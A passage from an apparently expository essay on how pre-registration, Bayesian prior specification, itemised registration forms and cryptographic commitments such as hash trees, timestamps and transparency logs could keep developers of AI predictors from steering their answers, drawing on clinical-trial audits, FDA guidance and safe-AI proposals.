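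Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the standard. The trial teams correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. Some editors thought that switching outcomes was acceptable as long as the main results stayed the same.

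These audits measure how often authors depart from their plans, but not how often a departure changes the conclusion. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite partly addresses this. In the eight studies that checked, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

Psychologists have a similar record. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at articles in *Psychological Science* that had earned a badge for pre-registration between 2015 and 2017. They found 38 plans but had to set aside 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. In the remaining 27 studies, researchers followed their plans completely in two and disclosed all their deviations in one. In each of the other 24, they made at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical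 analysis or the rules for excluding data.

Some deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Others gave the authors room for choice, such as dropping participants under a rule that was not in the plan. Readers can't tell which changes were harmless unless the authors explain them.

Larger samples show the same pattern. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 pre-registrations with the articles that followed. In 52 per cent of the studies, researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis, in 57 per cent they added one, and in 18 per cent they changed the direction of a prediction. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues checked whether the plans for 300 psychology studies contained enough information for someone else to carry them out. Researchers were better at specifying how they would measure their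 variables than at specifying the rest of the study. As in the smaller sample, plans and articles differed mainly in their statistical models, exclusion rules and data collection procedures.

Even prominent advocates of pre-registration have failed to do it properly. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues, including several such advocates, published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tried to repeat 16 new findings, using large samples and registered plans, and reported success in 86 per cent of attempts. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The team had registered plans for individual experiments, but had wrongly stated that the overall analysis behind the paper's title was also pre-registered. The editors also objected that the team had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge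 of the data. The team accepted that their pre-registration statement was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

Peer review had missed the false statement. Critics could challenge it because the project's records were public, so the registry helped to correct the error, but only after somebody read the records.

### Why a sceptical reader should ask for a plan

The evidence so far concerns how people behave. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) asks the more basic question of why a rational reader would care what an analyst planned before seeing the data. A person working alone has no reason to cheat and so needs no plan, and the same is true of two people who want the same thing. A plan becomes useful when an analyst has private information and wants a different outcome from the reader.

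Their model fits a drug company that wants approval and a regulator that wants to approve only drugs that work. It has four steps:

1. The regulator announces which messages the company may send and how the decision will depend on the message and the reported results.
2. The company sends its message before seeing any data. It may already know things that the regulator does not, such as which trial sites are likely to produce results.
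3. The company sees the data and chooses which results to report. It can leave results out but can't falsify them.
4. The regulator applies the announced rule.

The regulator doesn't know which results exist. If it did, it could demand all of them and reject the drug if any were missing. But a site might have failed to produce a result, so the company can always claim that a missing result never existed.

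#### An example with two trial sites

Kasy and Spiess imagine two sites that each measure the same effect with a standard error of 1. Site 1 has a 90 per cent chance of producing a result, and site 2 has a 50 per cent chance. If the regulator has only one result, it approves the drug when that result is above 1.645, which keeps the error rate at 5 per cent. If it has both, it adds them, divides the sum by √2 and applies the same threshold.

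Suppose that site 1 reports 1.9 and site 2 reports −0.5. Together they give 0.99, and the drug fails. If the company hides site 2's result, a trusting regulator sees only the 1.9 and approves the drug. When both sites have results and the drug does nothing, this kind of selection raises the error rate from 5 to about 11 per cent. With ten sites, Kasy and Spiess put the error rate at close to 50 per cent.

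The table shows how often the regulator would approve a drug with no effect, and one with a true effect of 2, under each of several possible rules. The rates are averaged over which sites produce results.

| The regulator's rule | Approves a useless drug | Approves a drug that works |
|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever the company reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
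| Look only at site 1 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the company name its sites in advance and require all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

The last rule detects almost as many good drugs as the trusting one while keeping errors below 5 per cent. It works because the company knows which sites are working but hasn't yet seen their results. Naming every working site then gives it the best chance of approval, so it has a reason to tell the truth. Once it has seen the results, it would rather name only the sites with good ones, so its list is no longer informative.

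#### Why the best rule assumes the worst

Kasy and Spiess prove that a decision rule can work in this setting only if it meets two conditions. Reporting an additional result must never hurt the company, or the company would hide it. The company must also do best, on average, by sending a message that reflects what it knows. The second condition also defines a proper scoring rule in forecasting, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs.

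For significance tests, the best rule that meets these conditions takes a simple form. Before seeing the data, the company chooses any test t that would use all the results and has an error rate of at most 5 per cent. The regulator then applies:

b(reported results) = the lowest value of t(X′) over all complete datasets X′ that match the reported results

Here t(X′) is the probability that the test approves the drug on the data X′. The regulator fills every gap in the data with the values worst for the company, and approves the drug if it would still pass.

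If the regulator filled gaps with anything better than the worst possible value, some companies would gain by hiding results. For example, if it assumed an average result, a company with a below-average result would gain by leaving it out. Assuming the worst possible value removes this incentive. It also controls the error rate, because a drug that would have failed on the full data can never pass on partial data. A harsher rule would reject more good drugs without any benefit.

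The rule makes no allowance for honest failures. Kasy and Spiess illustrate the consequence with two treatments from an experiment on ways of motivating people to do a dull task. The best plan had a 52 per cent chance of detecting an effect when both treatments were certain to produce data, but only a 32 per cent chance when one treatment had a 50 per cent chance of producing data and the other 70 per cent. If the plan also had to be simple enough to write down easily, the analyst did best to ignore the less reliable treatment, and the chance of detecting an effect fell to 26 per cent.

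For an AI predictor, the equivalent rule would treat any missing promised answer as the one the developer least wants to give. The developer would then gain nothing by rerunning the system and reporting only the convenient runs.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice: the effort of writing a detailed plan, reviewers who can ask for missing results, and the analyst's reputation. Kasy and Spiess also assume that the analyst and the reader start with the same prior, so that conflicts in the model come only from different interests, not different beliefs. Their result therefore supports commitments about which evidence to report, but it does not show whether a reader should accept a prior that the developer chose.

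### Can registration improve a bad theory?

Some critics think that pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that psychology suffers mainly from weak theories. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the prediction being tested. Otherwise, a significant result provides little support for the theory, however carefully the researchers followed their plan. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect that writing plans will lead researchers to better theories, since even a prediction chosen by tossing a coin can be registered.

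Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, makes a different objection. He argues that knowing what researchers originally intended adds nothing to the case for a hypothesis if the researchers are open about what they did. They can explain the reasons for their hypotheses, publish their data and code, and show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses.

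Defenders concede much of the first objection. Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, argues that registration lets other people judge how severe a test was, not that it makes a theory good or a result true. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Suppose two researchers report the same significant effect of the same drug. One planned to measure only that outcome, while the other measured 20 independent outcomes and chose the best. If the drug does nothing, the first had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result and the second had a 64 per cent chance. Their published results could look identical, but a dated plan would reveal the difference.

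Rubin's alternative would reveal it too if the second researcher published all 20 outcomes. But readers would have to know that the published data were complete, and in Kasy and Spiess's model they can't. A prior commitment therefore adds most when outsiders can't check whether anything is missing, since openness after the event is enough when they can.

The criticism by Szollosi and colleagues applies more strongly to AI predictors, since a developer can register a poor prior and follow it exactly. Lakens's defence also depends on readers understanding the plan well enough to see what it ruled out, and a learned prior is much harder to understand in this way than a page of planned tests.

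## What would a developer have to write down?

A developer could register "a broad prior that favours short theories" and still choose almost any answer later, much as economists who registered "health outcomes" could pick a measurement afterwards. To prevent this, the registration needs enough detail for a second team to rebuild the predictor and get the same answers. Two proposals for safe AI would specify some of that detail. Drug regulators and machine-learning researchers have specified more of it, though for much simpler systems.

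### Two partial proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and outsiders can audit this proof.

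The proof ties the developer to a particular world model, because a different model would need a new proof. But the definition doesn't require the developer to write the model down by a set date or to publish it. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally let society decide together how much risk is acceptable, but their definition has no similar rule for the world model. They want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. If a chemical company's model leaves out one of the ways a compound can damage the liver, the verifier may correctly prove that the compound is safe according to the model, even though the compound is dangerous.

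The Scientist AI design would fix more. Bengio and colleagues hold the prior and dataset constant during training. The developer may choose between saved versions of the network only by measures calculated from that dataset, not by what happened after people used the network's answers. Safety questions must make up at least a set share of training. The Scaffold's choices must follow audited criteria, which may include performance on a fixed set of tests.

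Each of these rules could go straight into a registration. Bengio and colleagues are much less specific about the prior, giving an example but no exact formula. Their safety argument also doesn't require advance publication. Neither proposal is a complete registration scheme.

### How the US drug regulator treats priors

A drug company that analyses a trial with Bayesian methods chooses the prior and also profits if the drug wins approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this problem in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance released on 12 January. Its recommendations are not binding. The guidance was still a draft on 5 June, according to *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader.

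The FDA wants companies to state and justify the full prior in the trial protocol. They should also set the procedure for producing it. Before searching for earlier studies, they should write down which kinds will count. They should then list the sources they used and those they rejected, with reasons, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug.

The protocol should also define success, usually in this form:

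P(d > a | data) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the company must reach. A company that left a or c unspecified could turn a failed trial into a success without changing the prior. It can set them so that a useless drug has only a small chance of passing, typically at most 2.5 per cent. Or it can interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98 per cent probability of benefit means a 2 per cent probability of no benefit. The FDA accepts this interpretation only if the prior accurately reflects the earlier evidence.

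In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) considers the explicit prior an advantage. Conventional trials also depend on earlier beliefs, for example when a company guesses the size of an effect to decide how many patients to recruit. Writing those beliefs down as a prior lets other people dispute them.

#### Sceptical and informative priors

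A sceptical prior gives little probability to very large effects. The FDA suggests that one might suit a drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed, but says that such priors have not been standard practice. A sceptical prior on a drug's benefits makes approval harder. The term needs care when the effect is a harm, because a developer could also call a prior "sceptical" if it gave little probability to large harms, and that prior would make a dangerous drug look safer.

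An informative prior uses data from outside the trial. For example, the main analysis of a late-stage trial of Rebyota, which the FDA approved in 2022 to prevent a recurring bowel infection, also used data from an earlier trial. Companies also use data from adult trials when they test a drug in children, and must then decide how much weight to give the adult data.

Suppose 8 of 400 adults had a side effect, and the company now tests 100 children. As Ji explains, a prior for a rate can work like a count of extra patients. If each adult counts as much as each child, the prior is worth 400 patients, which is called its effective sample size. If each adult counts a quarter as much, the prior is worth 100. The estimated rate is the number of patients with the side effect divided by the total number of patients, with the prior's patients included in both counts.

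| Prior | Effective sample size | Estimate if 5 of 100 children have the side effect | Estimate if 10 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at full weight | 400 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Adults at quarter weight | 100 | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| No adults, all rates equally likely | 2 | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Equal mixture of full weight and no adults | depends on the data | 3.2% | 10.6% |

When the adult data get full weight, the estimate hardly changes if the number of children with the side effect doubles. The mixture instead adjusts the weight on the adult prior according to the children's results. That weight starts at 50 per cent. Five cases among the children would raise it to 81 per cent, because that result fits the adult data fairly well, while ten cases would instead lower it to 3 per cent. The FDA notes that adaptive methods like this protect against a prior that conflicts with the new data, but they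 have more settings for the company to choose and justify.

Even the prior that treats all rates as equally likely adds two imaginary patients to the data, one of whom has the side effect. If none of the 100 children had it, the estimate would still be about 1 per cent, which is a hundred times too high if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The FDA warns that priors meant to carry no information can have a large effect when data are scarce, and does not recommend any one way to construct them.

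#### Testing and reporting the prior

The FDA asks companies to report how much the prior influences the result. Companies can give the prior's effective sample size and the estimate the prior would produce by itself. They should also plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors, and report those results.

Before the trial, companies should simulate it many times to see how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion. The simulated drugs should include some with no effect. If a company drew all of them from its own prior, it would learn only how the design performs when that prior is right. The FDA therefore suggests generating them from several other priors, including pessimistic ones. It also wants the code, the software versions and the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random calculation repeatable).

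Most of this could apply to an AI predictor, but the FDA has two advantages. It reviews the prior before the trial and can object to it, whereas a developer who simply publishes a prior needs nobody's agreement. A trial also has a few main questions that are known in advance, while a general predictor will face questions that nobody listed. The predictor's prior may carry as much weight as thousands of cases on one question and as little as two cases on another. A developer could report the effective sample size for a sample of typical questions, but would have to say how it chose them.

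### A registration form for predictive models

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model on a test set, which is data they keep back during training. The score is reliable only if they haven't adjusted the model after seeing its test results. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a form to prevent such adjustments and to stop researchers from redefining the problem until the results look good.

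They illustrate the second danger with a study of social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right nearly 100 per cent of the time. A model that used the same data to predict the number of shares explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Few posts reach ten shares, so answering "no" every time would give a high score.

Researchers complete the form in two stages. Before training, they state the research question, the outcome, the inputs, how they will construct the training and test data, and any filtering or other changes to the data. They also state how they will measure success and which simpler models they will compare theirs with. After training but before opening the test set, they describe the method, its settings, the random seed and the computing budget. They say whether they have already seen the test data, list any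 further analyses they plan, and report changes since the first stage.

#### What happened when six students used it

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute online sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey, choosing from 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible inputs. They received the training data beforehand with the outcomes shuffled, so they could see how common each answer was but not which inputs went with which outcomes.

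Most students seemed to find the first stage easy, but a few had trouble making decisions or overlooked that their answers had to specify an exact plan. Several needed reminders to choose their variables or decide how to process them. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, another considered two ways of filling in missing answers, and a third forgot to set a random seed and noticed only at the second stage. One student had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the average because of the registration.

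At the end, Hofman and colleagues asked what the students would do if the test score was disappointing. Three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. Two thought they should be able to keep updating their registrations, which would defeat the purpose. Even so, five of the six saw benefits in the form.

The study shows how easily trained researchers leave gaps in a plan, even when they have a completed example and can ask the form's designers for help. A developer who fills in a much longer form alone will probably leave more gaps. The study had only six students and no comparison group, so it can't show that the form makes results more reliable.

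The form also lets researchers choose the type of model after the first stage, because an untouched test set gives a fair score whatever they choose. An AI predictor often has no such check. For a new compound, for example, there is no known answer to compare with the prediction, so the developer must also commit to the type of model in advance.

### An itemised specification

The FDA's draft covers most of what a developer should record about a prior, and the form by Hofman and colleagues suggests when to record it. A developer could register the rules for building the predictor before training it, then register the finished network and the rules for using it before asking the first question. The table lists nine items and, for each, the steering that remains possible if the developer leaves it open.

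| Item | What to fix | Steering if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Description language | Vocabulary, grammar and the rule for measuring length | Make an unwelcome theory longer, which lowers its prior |
| Prior | The complete formula or program, with every constant | Choose the prior that gives the desired answer from the known data |
| Hypothesis generator | The program or network, and any hypotheses it must include | Leave out an unwelcome explanation or add convenient rivals |
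| Data and processing | Sources, cut-off date, exclusions, and which records count as measurements | Drop inconvenient studies or treat a company's claim as a fact |
| Training code and random seed | Code, software versions, seed, and the rules for stopping and for choosing a saved version | Train many networks and keep the most convenient one |
| Inference budget | Number of hypothesis sets per question, number of runs, and their seeds | Stop or rerun the calculation when that helps |
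| Prompts | All text added to the question, and the rule for selecting background material | Supply context that favours one answer |
| Question wording | Outcome, population, period and threshold | Ask a version of the question that has a reassuring answer |
| Rules for abstaining | The harm, its threshold and units, and what to publish about refusals | Withhold unwelcome answers |

Some of these items, such as the wording of a question, can matter as much as the prior, even though they look like minor engineering details. Suppose a predictor estimates that a drug will cause liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients a year, and 50,000 people take it. The predictor gives a probability of 0.01 per cent if the question is whether a particular patient will have liver failure this year, but more than 99 per cent if the question is whether at least one patient will.

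The rules for abstaining also involve a choice of units. Bengio and colleagues measure an increase in harm in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. A rise in p from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 40 to 50 per cent adds 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer in the first case but release it in the second, even though the second rise is ten times as large in percentage points.

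The calculation also needs a lower limit for p, because the log-odds of a zero probability are infinite. If the developer sets this limit at 1 in 1,000, the calculation treats every smaller probability as 1 in 1,000. An answer that raised the chance of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000 would then count as adding no risk. A registration that gave only the threshold would not reveal this.

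### An invented predictor of drug side effects

Imagine a company that sells a predictor of liver injury. When patients in a drug trial develop liver injuries, the predictor weighs three explanations, which are the drug, the illness it treats, and another medicine that the patients take. The company's registration might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description language | A published list of 5,000 medical terms, with a code of equal length for every drug |
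| Prior | The share of each explanation among 40 earlier drugs whose cases investigators resolved: the drug 20%, the illness 50%, another medicine 30%. Within an explanation, each extra bit of detail halves the probability |
| Hypothesis generator | A published program that always includes all three explanations and can't add a fourth |
| Data and processing | All trials in a named public registry up to 1 January 2026, with a list of exclusions and reasons. Company statements count as claims |
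| Training code and random seed | Published code and software versions, seed 4171, 200,000 training steps, final version kept |
| Inference budget | 100 hypothesis sets per question and a single run, with a seed calculated from the text of the question |
| Prompts | The question and the drug's complete trial record, with nothing added |
| Question wording | "Is drug X the main cause of the liver injuries in its trials?" |
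| Rules for abstaining | No answer if the trials had fewer than 100 patients in total. The company publishes every refusal |

A customer now asks whether a new drug caused the injuries seen in its trials. The pattern of injuries has a probability of 0.6 if the drug is the cause, 0.2 if the illness is, and 0.1 if another medicine is. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.12, 0.10 and 0.03, which add up to 0.25. The probability that the drug is the cause is therefore 0.12/0.25, or 48 per cent.

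If the company had not specified in advance which data to use, it could now decide that trials from before 2000 were unreliable. Suppose this removes ten of the 40 earlier drugs, including five of the eight that caused injuries. The prior for the drug falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and the answer falls from 48 to 29 per cent.

If the company had left the hypothesis generator open, it could add a fourth explanation that fits the record closely, such as an infection at one of the hospitals. Suppose it gives this explanation a prior of 20 per cent and scales down the others to make room, and that the observed pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the new explanation. The answer then falls to 25 per cent. With both changes it falls to 14 per cent, and the company could offer a plausible reason for each change.

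If the inference budget were left open, the company could rerun the generator's random sampling until it got an answer it liked. Suppose half of the hypothesis sets give 30 per cent and half give 66 per cent, for an average of 48. If each run used only one set, ten runs would almost certainly produce at least one answer of 30 per cent. If each run averaged 100 sets, the lowest of ten answers would typically be about 45 per cent. A large budget for each run therefore limits what the company can gain from undetected reruns.

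Registration stops the company from making these changes after it sees the drug's record, but the company could still exclude the older trials before registering. If a network had learned the prior from data, the company would register the network's weights and training recipe, and there would be no 20 per cent figure for anyone to question.

### One prior or a declared set?

The company could defend priors other than 20 per cent, so it could register several and report the answer under each. The table shows the results for three priors, keeping the other two explanations in the same proportion to each other. The last column assumes three independent trial records with the same pattern.

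| Prior that the drug is the cause | Answer after one record | Answer after three records |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 82% |
| 20% | 48% | 91% |
| 40% | 71% | 96% |

After one record, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a customer who saw only the 48 per cent wouldn't know this. After three records, the answer strongly favours the drug under all three priors, so the customer has less need to trust the company's choice of prior.

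Dalrymple and colleagues allow either a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, but averaging the priors into a single distribution would hide their disagreement. If the company gave its three priors equal weight, it would get a single prior of about 23 per cent and a single answer of 53 per cent.

A company that registers a set of priors could still steer the result by choosing which ones to include. It could register only priors between 5 and 10 per cent to make a low answer look robust. If it wanted the question to stay open, it could add extreme priors to make the range of answers too wide to be useful. With priors of 0.1 and 99 per cent, the answers after one record would run from 0.4 to 99.7 per cent. Outside experts could nominate some of the priors, but someone would still have to decide which ones were reasonable. Registering a set also doesn't help with an explanation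 that every prior in it leaves out.

A range also doesn't determine what to do. Suppose a drug needs a warning label if it is more likely than not to be the cause of the injuries. The single prior of 20 per cent leads to no warning, but the set of priors gives some answers above 50 per cent and some below. The company would also have to register a decision rule, because otherwise it could choose one after seeing the answers. Acting on the highest estimate of harm is the cautious choice, but a guardrail that did this with a wide set of priors would block almost everything.

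The FDA's approach avoids much of this difficulty, because one registered prior determines the main result and the registered alternatives show how far that result depends on it. For the same reasons, it seems the better choice for AI predictors. Testing the alternatives is easy when people write the prior by hand, since the company in the example only has to repeat a short calculation. With a learned prior, each alternative may require another training run on different data, and it would be hard to tell whether a few such runs covered the range of reasonable priors.

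## How does a cryptographic commitment work, and what does it prove?

A developer who posts a registration on the company website can edit the page later, and the new version will look like the original. A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable. The developer publishes a short value calculated from the registration, and can't feasibly find a different text that gives the same value.

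### Binding and hiding

A commitment scheme has two phases. First the developer calculates a value from a text and publishes the value. Later the developer opens the commitment by revealing the text, and anyone can check that it matches the published value. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties that make this secure. The scheme is binding if nobody can open the commitment to a different text, and hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the text before the developer reveals it.

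No scheme can guarantee both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A perfectly hiding commitment has to be compatible with every possible text, so an opponent with enough power could find a second text that fits. In practice, at least one of the two relies on a calculation that would take any real computer far too long. A developer who publishes the registration straight away needs only binding.

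### Building a commitment from a hash function

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find a collision, which is two different files with the same hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is one page or a network with billions of weights.

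The company that sells the liver-injury predictor could commit to its registration as follows:

1. It writes the complete registration in a file, m.
2. It generates a secret random number, r, that is 256 bits long.
3. It calculates c = H(r, m), the hash of the number followed by the text, and publishes c.
4. On the opening date it publishes r and m.
5. Anyone can calculate H(r, m) again and compare the result with c.

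If the company lowers the drug's prior from 20 to 10 per cent between steps 3 and 4, the values in step 5 won't match.

The random number r is necessary because priors are easy to guess. The company's prior consists of three percentages that add up to 100, and to one decimal place there are only 501,501 such combinations. If the company published the hash of the prior alone, a rival could hash every combination on an ordinary computer in about a second and see which one matched. With r included, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ numbers for each combination. The company must store r safely, because it can't open the commitment without it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had lost r or was refusing to reveal it.

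#### When the hash function is weak

Binding fails once somebody can find collisions. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that a PlayStation 3 had predicted the next president, and they published a hash of the prediction. They explained on the same page that they had prepared twelve documents with that hash, naming winners from Barack Obama and John McCain to Paris Hilton. They used MD5, a hash function that other researchers had broken in 2004. Each of the eleven collisions took less than two days on the PlayStation and a PC.

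The documents looked normal because the random-looking bits that made the hashes collide were in a hidden image. A file of network weights has even more room for such bits, since it holds billions of numbers whose last digits barely affect the network's answers. If the hash function is broken, a developer could prepare a neutral network and a slanted one that both match the same commitment.

*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes a forecaster who publishes the hash first and chooses the forecast afterwards. At the end of the year, the forecaster writes down the true closing prices of 500 shares, then adds rambling prophecies chosen so that the whole message hashes to the published value. Kelsey and Kohno estimate that this would take about 2¹⁷² steps for SHA-256, which is far beyond any computer but far below the 2²⁵⁶ steps one might expect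 from the length of the hash.

### Committing to a list of hypotheses

A hash tree lets a developer commit to a long list with one value and later open a single entry. Suppose the company's list has four explanations for liver injuries: the drug (20 per cent), the illness (45), another medicine (25) and a hospital infection (10). The company hashes each entry with its own random number, which gives A, B, C and D. It then combines the hashes in pairs:

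E = H(A, B)  F = H(C, D)  root = H(E, F)

The company publishes only the root. To prove that "another medicine, 25 per cent" was on the list, it reveals that entry, its random number, D and E. A customer calculates C from the entry and its random number, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the result matches the published root, the entry was on the list. The customer learns nothing about the other three entries, because each has its own random number.

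The proof stays short as the list grows. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) shows that proving one entry is in a list of N takes about log₂N extra hashes, so proving that one hypothesis is in a list of a million takes 20.

However, the proof shows only that an entry is on the list. A customer who suspects that the company left out an explanation can check only if the company opens the whole list. The company could also list "another medicine" twice, with priors of 25 and 5 per cent, and later open whichever entry suited it. If the hypothesis generator is a network that produces hypotheses on demand, there is no list, so the developer has to commit to the network and its random seeds instead.

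### Fixing the date

To show that a prior came before a question, the developer also needs a trustworthy date. Haber and Stornetta first consider a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that stores each document with the date it arrived. The service can read the document, needs space to store it, and could lose it or falsify the date. Sending only a hash keeps the document private and reduces the storage needed. If the service signs the hash and date and returns them to the client, it doesn't need to keep records that it could lose.

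To stop the service from issuing false dates, Haber and Stornetta link the certificates in a chain, each containing information from the one before. The service can't date a document later than it arrived, because the certificate would need information from requests the service hasn't received yet. It can't back-date a document either, because other clients already hold the certificates from that time. It could still invent a whole chain with fake clients, but the chain would have to be long enough to exhaust anyone who checked it.

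Their alternative uses the document's hash to select witnesses at random, each of whom signs the date. If half of the possible witnesses were willing to lie and a document needed 100 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10³⁰ versions of the document before the hash selected only liars.

Bayer and colleagues also propose combining all of a day's documents in a hash tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which is a cheap way to make the date public. Libraries keep copies, so nobody can change the root later. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company named Surety has used these methods since 1995 and was still publishing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018.

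A timestamp shows that the text existed by a certain date, but the developer could have written it earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp only as evidence against back-dating. It can show that the prior came before a particular question, but not that the developer chose the prior without expecting that question.

A timestamp also becomes doubtful if somebody later breaks the hash function it relied on. To prevent this, the holder can stamp the document again with a newer function before the old one fails. The 1991 paper suggested stamping only the old certificate, but Bayer and colleagues noticed that this lets the holder swap in another document with the same old hash, so the new stamp has to cover both the document and its certificate.

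### Public logs

The largest working system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser recognises a genuine site by its certificate, which a certificate authority issues. Before 2013, an authority could issue a false certificate for use against a few people, and perhaps nobody else would ever see it. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers now generally reject a certificate without proof of submission (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

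Each log is a hash tree that only grows. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a short proof that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a log grows from four entries to seven. The old root becomes the left half of the new tree, so the log's operator needs to supply only the hash of the right half. Anyone who saved the old root can combine it with that hash and check that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the check would fail.

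A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to customers and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass its own checks, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this. To address it, independent witnesses check and sign each new root, and users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If four out of five must sign, two conflicting roots can both pass only if at least three witnesses sign both. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out, witnesses don't look at what the entries contain, so somebody else has to read the registrations.

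A log for AI predictors would not cost much. McPherrin cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for a website log that runs on one server. But logs can close, so a registration that has to last for decades needs copies elsewhere. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 in favour of a newer design.

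Developers can already log model files in this way. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces a free tool that signs models of any format and size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software calculates a hash of the model and records the signing in a public log. The hash identifies the file, the signature identifies who signed it, and the log shows when.

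Signing is mainly meant to protect users from outsiders, such as an attacker who replaces a model with malware, one of the dangers described in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. It restrains the developer less, because a developer can sign a slanted model as easily as a neutral one. It also doesn't directly help customers who send questions over the internet and never receive the model file. They need proof that the answer came from the signed model, which requires further techniques.

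### One correct forecast among 1,024

A valid commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true or sensible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for web data, where cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it is raining.

A commitment also doesn't prove that its author made only one commitment. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. Someone could commit separately to a forecast for each combination, wait for the results, then reveal the correct forecast without mentioning the other 1,023. The hash would match, the date would be genuine and all ten predictions would be correct, even if the author knew nothing about the events.

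The Bayes factor measures how much this weakens the evidence. An author who always knows the outcomes can always open a correct forecast. If all 1,024 combinations of outcomes are equally likely, an author who guesses can do so with probability k/1,024 after sealing k different forecasts. The Bayes factor in favour of knowledge is therefore 1,024/k, which is 1,024 for a single forecast, 32 for 32 forecasts, and 1 for the full set. A reader who doesn't know k can't tell which value applies.

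Counting published hashes doesn't reveal k either, because a predictor can put all 1,024 forecasts in one hash tree and publish only its root. Readers should therefore reject any opening that shows only part of a tree.

A developer could seal several priors and later open only the one that suits it, even if the priors don't cover every possibility. The liver-injury company could seal priors of 10, 20 and 40 per cent for the new drug, look at the drug's record, and then open the prior that gave the most convenient answer.

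Someone who posts a sealed forecast on an internet forum can easily choose never to reveal it. In January 2011, a pseudonymous LessWrong user posted a hash in Quirinus_Quirrell (2011), *A Sealed Prediction*. Nearly eight years later, another user noted that the text had never appeared. That user had seen many hashed predictions but none revealed, and compared any future success to one winning lottery ticket among all the losing ones.

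#### A registry that opens every entry

The remedy is a single public registry in which every entry must be opened. George's *Sealed Predictions* describes a small version of this, a site for forecasts. Users can't delete a sealed claim, and the site publishes it automatically on a date chosen in advance, so everyone sees the failures as well as the successes.

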